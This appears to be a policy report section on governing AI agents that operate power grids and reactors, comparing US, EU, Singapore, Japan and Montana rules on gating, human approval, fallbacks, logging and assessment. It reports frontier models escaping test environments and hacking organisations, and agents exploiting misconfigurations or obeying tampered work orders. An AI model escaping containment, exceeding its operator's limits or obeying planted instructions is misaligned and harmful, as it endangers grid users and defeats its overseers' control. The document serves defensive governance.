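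Federal agencies have recommended ten voluntary practices for frontier AI systems, including cyber controls and independent testing (Johnson, 2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) went further and urged all organisations that use such systems to adopt them. The guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others reported that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026).

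NIST, NSA and CISA define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, such as moving physical actuators without authority. Actions directed by an attacker do not count as "uninstructed", and the agencies explicitly exclude prompt injection. If the grid agent opens a line on its own initiative, that is a control incident, but if a tampered work order leads it to open the line, that is a cybersecurity incident.

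Distinguishing failures caused by a planted instruction from other failures helps developers find faults in their models, but the distinction is hard to make in a control room. The operator sees the same open breaker in both cases and may need days to find out whether someone planted an instruction. A utility should therefore use one emergency procedure for both and classify the incident afterwards.

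The technical practices resemble the design of a gate. They include a strict list of permitted network connections, a monitored gateway for any access the agent needs, automatic enforcement of a written control policy, and a way to block or terminate the agent quickly. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, which supports treating the agent as hostile. But the gateway controls network access and does not have to predict what a permitted command would do to the grid, so a utility could follow the practices closely and still let through a command that causes an overload.

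The agencies recommend testing with attacks by both people and AI systems, but using AI attackers only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. A utility should therefore run an AI attacker on a simulator with no connection to its live network. Operators should also hold drills and strengthen containment before they restart an agent after an incident. Johnson reports that the agencies want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. A dispatcher still needs the authority to stop a grid agent at once, because an overloaded line could fail before an executive responds.

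CISA's November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. The techniques were familiar, but the attackers could work faster and against more targets. This makes a tampered work order more likely. CISA's remedies, such as patching promptly and granting minimal permissions, also protect the systems that supply a grid agent's documents.

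### What grid, nuclear and aviation rules already require

North American grid operators must follow reliability standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote them for human operators and conventional automation. Certified people must staff the positions that control the transmission grid in real time, and transmission operators must assess the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. Neither rule requires a person to approve every automatic action, and the next assessment could come long after an agent's command.

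The most useful precedent is NERC's standard for *remedial action schemes*, automatic systems that disconnect generators, customers or lines when predetermined conditions occur. Before such a scheme enters service, its owner must submit it to the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the wider grid. The coordinator's review considers what would happen if the scheme operated by mistake. An agent that opens lines could do similar damage, but it fits the definition poorly because it responds to whatever it reads instead of to predetermined conditions. It may therefore not get this stricter review, even though it is less predictable. A utility could close this gap voluntarily by submitting its agent, gate and fallback to the same process.

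US nuclear rules come closest to requiring human approval. Under the long-standing text of 10 CFR 50.54, a plant may not let anyone except a licensed operator manipulate the reactor's controls. Other equipment that could affect the reactor's power may be operated only with a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. A gate that holds each command until the operator approves it could meet the second requirement. The first is harder to meet, because the regulator would have to decide whether an agent counts as an unlicensed "anyone" or as automatic equipment. A 2025 presidential order gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) until November 2026 to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations, so plants need to check the current wording.

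The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI ranks possible uses by autonomy, from tools that inform a human decision to machines that operate without human intervention. The scale helps the regulator prepare for applications but does not authorise any of them.

In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap on AI safety distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. It also says engineers should avoid treating AI as a person, because responsibility stays with humans. US flight rules already make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is further along with detailed proposals on AI trustworthiness, but these are not yet binding requirements for language-model agents.

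### Rules elsewhere

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy in advance, and to define which actions a person must approve and when. For example, a utility could require approval before an agent opens a power line, but let it make small generator changes alone.

Japan's AI Safety Institute has concentrated on incident response. It argues that incidents are inevitable and that ordinary response methods do not deal well with AI whose reasons nobody can observe. It proposes judging systems by how well staff can see what the AI is doing and contain it. Without that ability, an organisation may have to suspend far more than the faulty part. If a utility depends on several agents, shutting them all down because one is faulty could cause a second emergency.

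Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 contains one of the few binding rules on AI control of critical infrastructure. It requires the deployer of such a system to have a risk management policy informed by a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The policy could include a gate that checks the system's actions at runtime, but the law does not require one.

### Five questions for each set of rules

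The table covers the rules and guidance that bear most directly on the grid agent, plus the reactor rules for comparison.

| | Check each action first? | Human approval? | Safe state after a failure? | Logs? | Outside assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (binding from December 2027) | Not required | Not for each action, but people must be able to intervene | Required when a person stops the system | Required, for at least six months | Not required for infrastructure |
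| NERC standards (binding now) | Not required | Not for each action, but certified operators must staff the control room | Mistaken operation considered for remedial action schemes | Security logs required for more important systems | Compliance audits, and design review of remedial action schemes |
| US reactor rules (binding, under revision) | Not required of an agent | Required for equipment that affects reactor power | Required of the separate protection system, or another state shown to be acceptable | Operating logs required | Review by the NRC as part of licensing |
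| CISA and partners on operational technology (voluntary) | Safe operating bounds advised | Advised for most active control | Return to conventional or manual control advised | Advised | Security audits advised, which the vendor may conduct |
| October 2026 incident practices (voluntary) | Automated policy enforcement advised | Not for each action | Rapid shutdown advised | Evidence retention advised | Independent auditors advised |

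None of these rules requires an operator to predict the physical effect of each agent command before releasing it. A legal requirement would stop companies from skipping the check to save money, and grid operators already have the necessary power-flow software. However, regulators could get a detailed requirement wrong. For example, a gate that ignores voltage and uses false measurements would satisfy a law that demanded "a digital twin check". A better rule would require the utility to name the hazards its gate prevents, show the evidence for each, and test the gate with bad data.

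American and European officials can cite the lack of suitable standards as a reason for moving slowly. CISA and its partners note that international AI standards are mostly designed for office and business systems, and the EU postponed its duties partly to give standards time to develop. This is a fair reason to delay detailed requirements, since companies might otherwise spend money on compliance work that they would have to redo. It is a much weaker reason to delay requirements for logging and a tested fallback, which grid engineers already understand. Deutsche Telekom's agent was adjusting a live network two years before the EU's new deadline, so waiting for complete standards leaves a period in which agents act with few specific duties in force.

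Responsibility after an accident is also unclear. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the division of duties among developers, deployers and users as future work. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. NIST, NSA and CISA do recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and coordination with those affected, but these practices are voluntary, so a factory that loses power has no right to an explanation under them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* for comprehensive emergency protocols because AI failures could spread across essential services. A utility can start with a contract that requires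 the agent's vendor to preserve its records, answer calls at night and help investigate incidents.

Mandatory outside assessment is harder to introduce quickly. An independent assessor might notice a hazard that the utility has overlooked, and the review of remedial action schemes shows that grid operators can work this way. But qualified assessors are scarce, and they need network details that would also help an attacker. Regulators could require outside assessment first for agents that can disconnect customers or open transmission lines, and let utilities assess advisory tools themselves.
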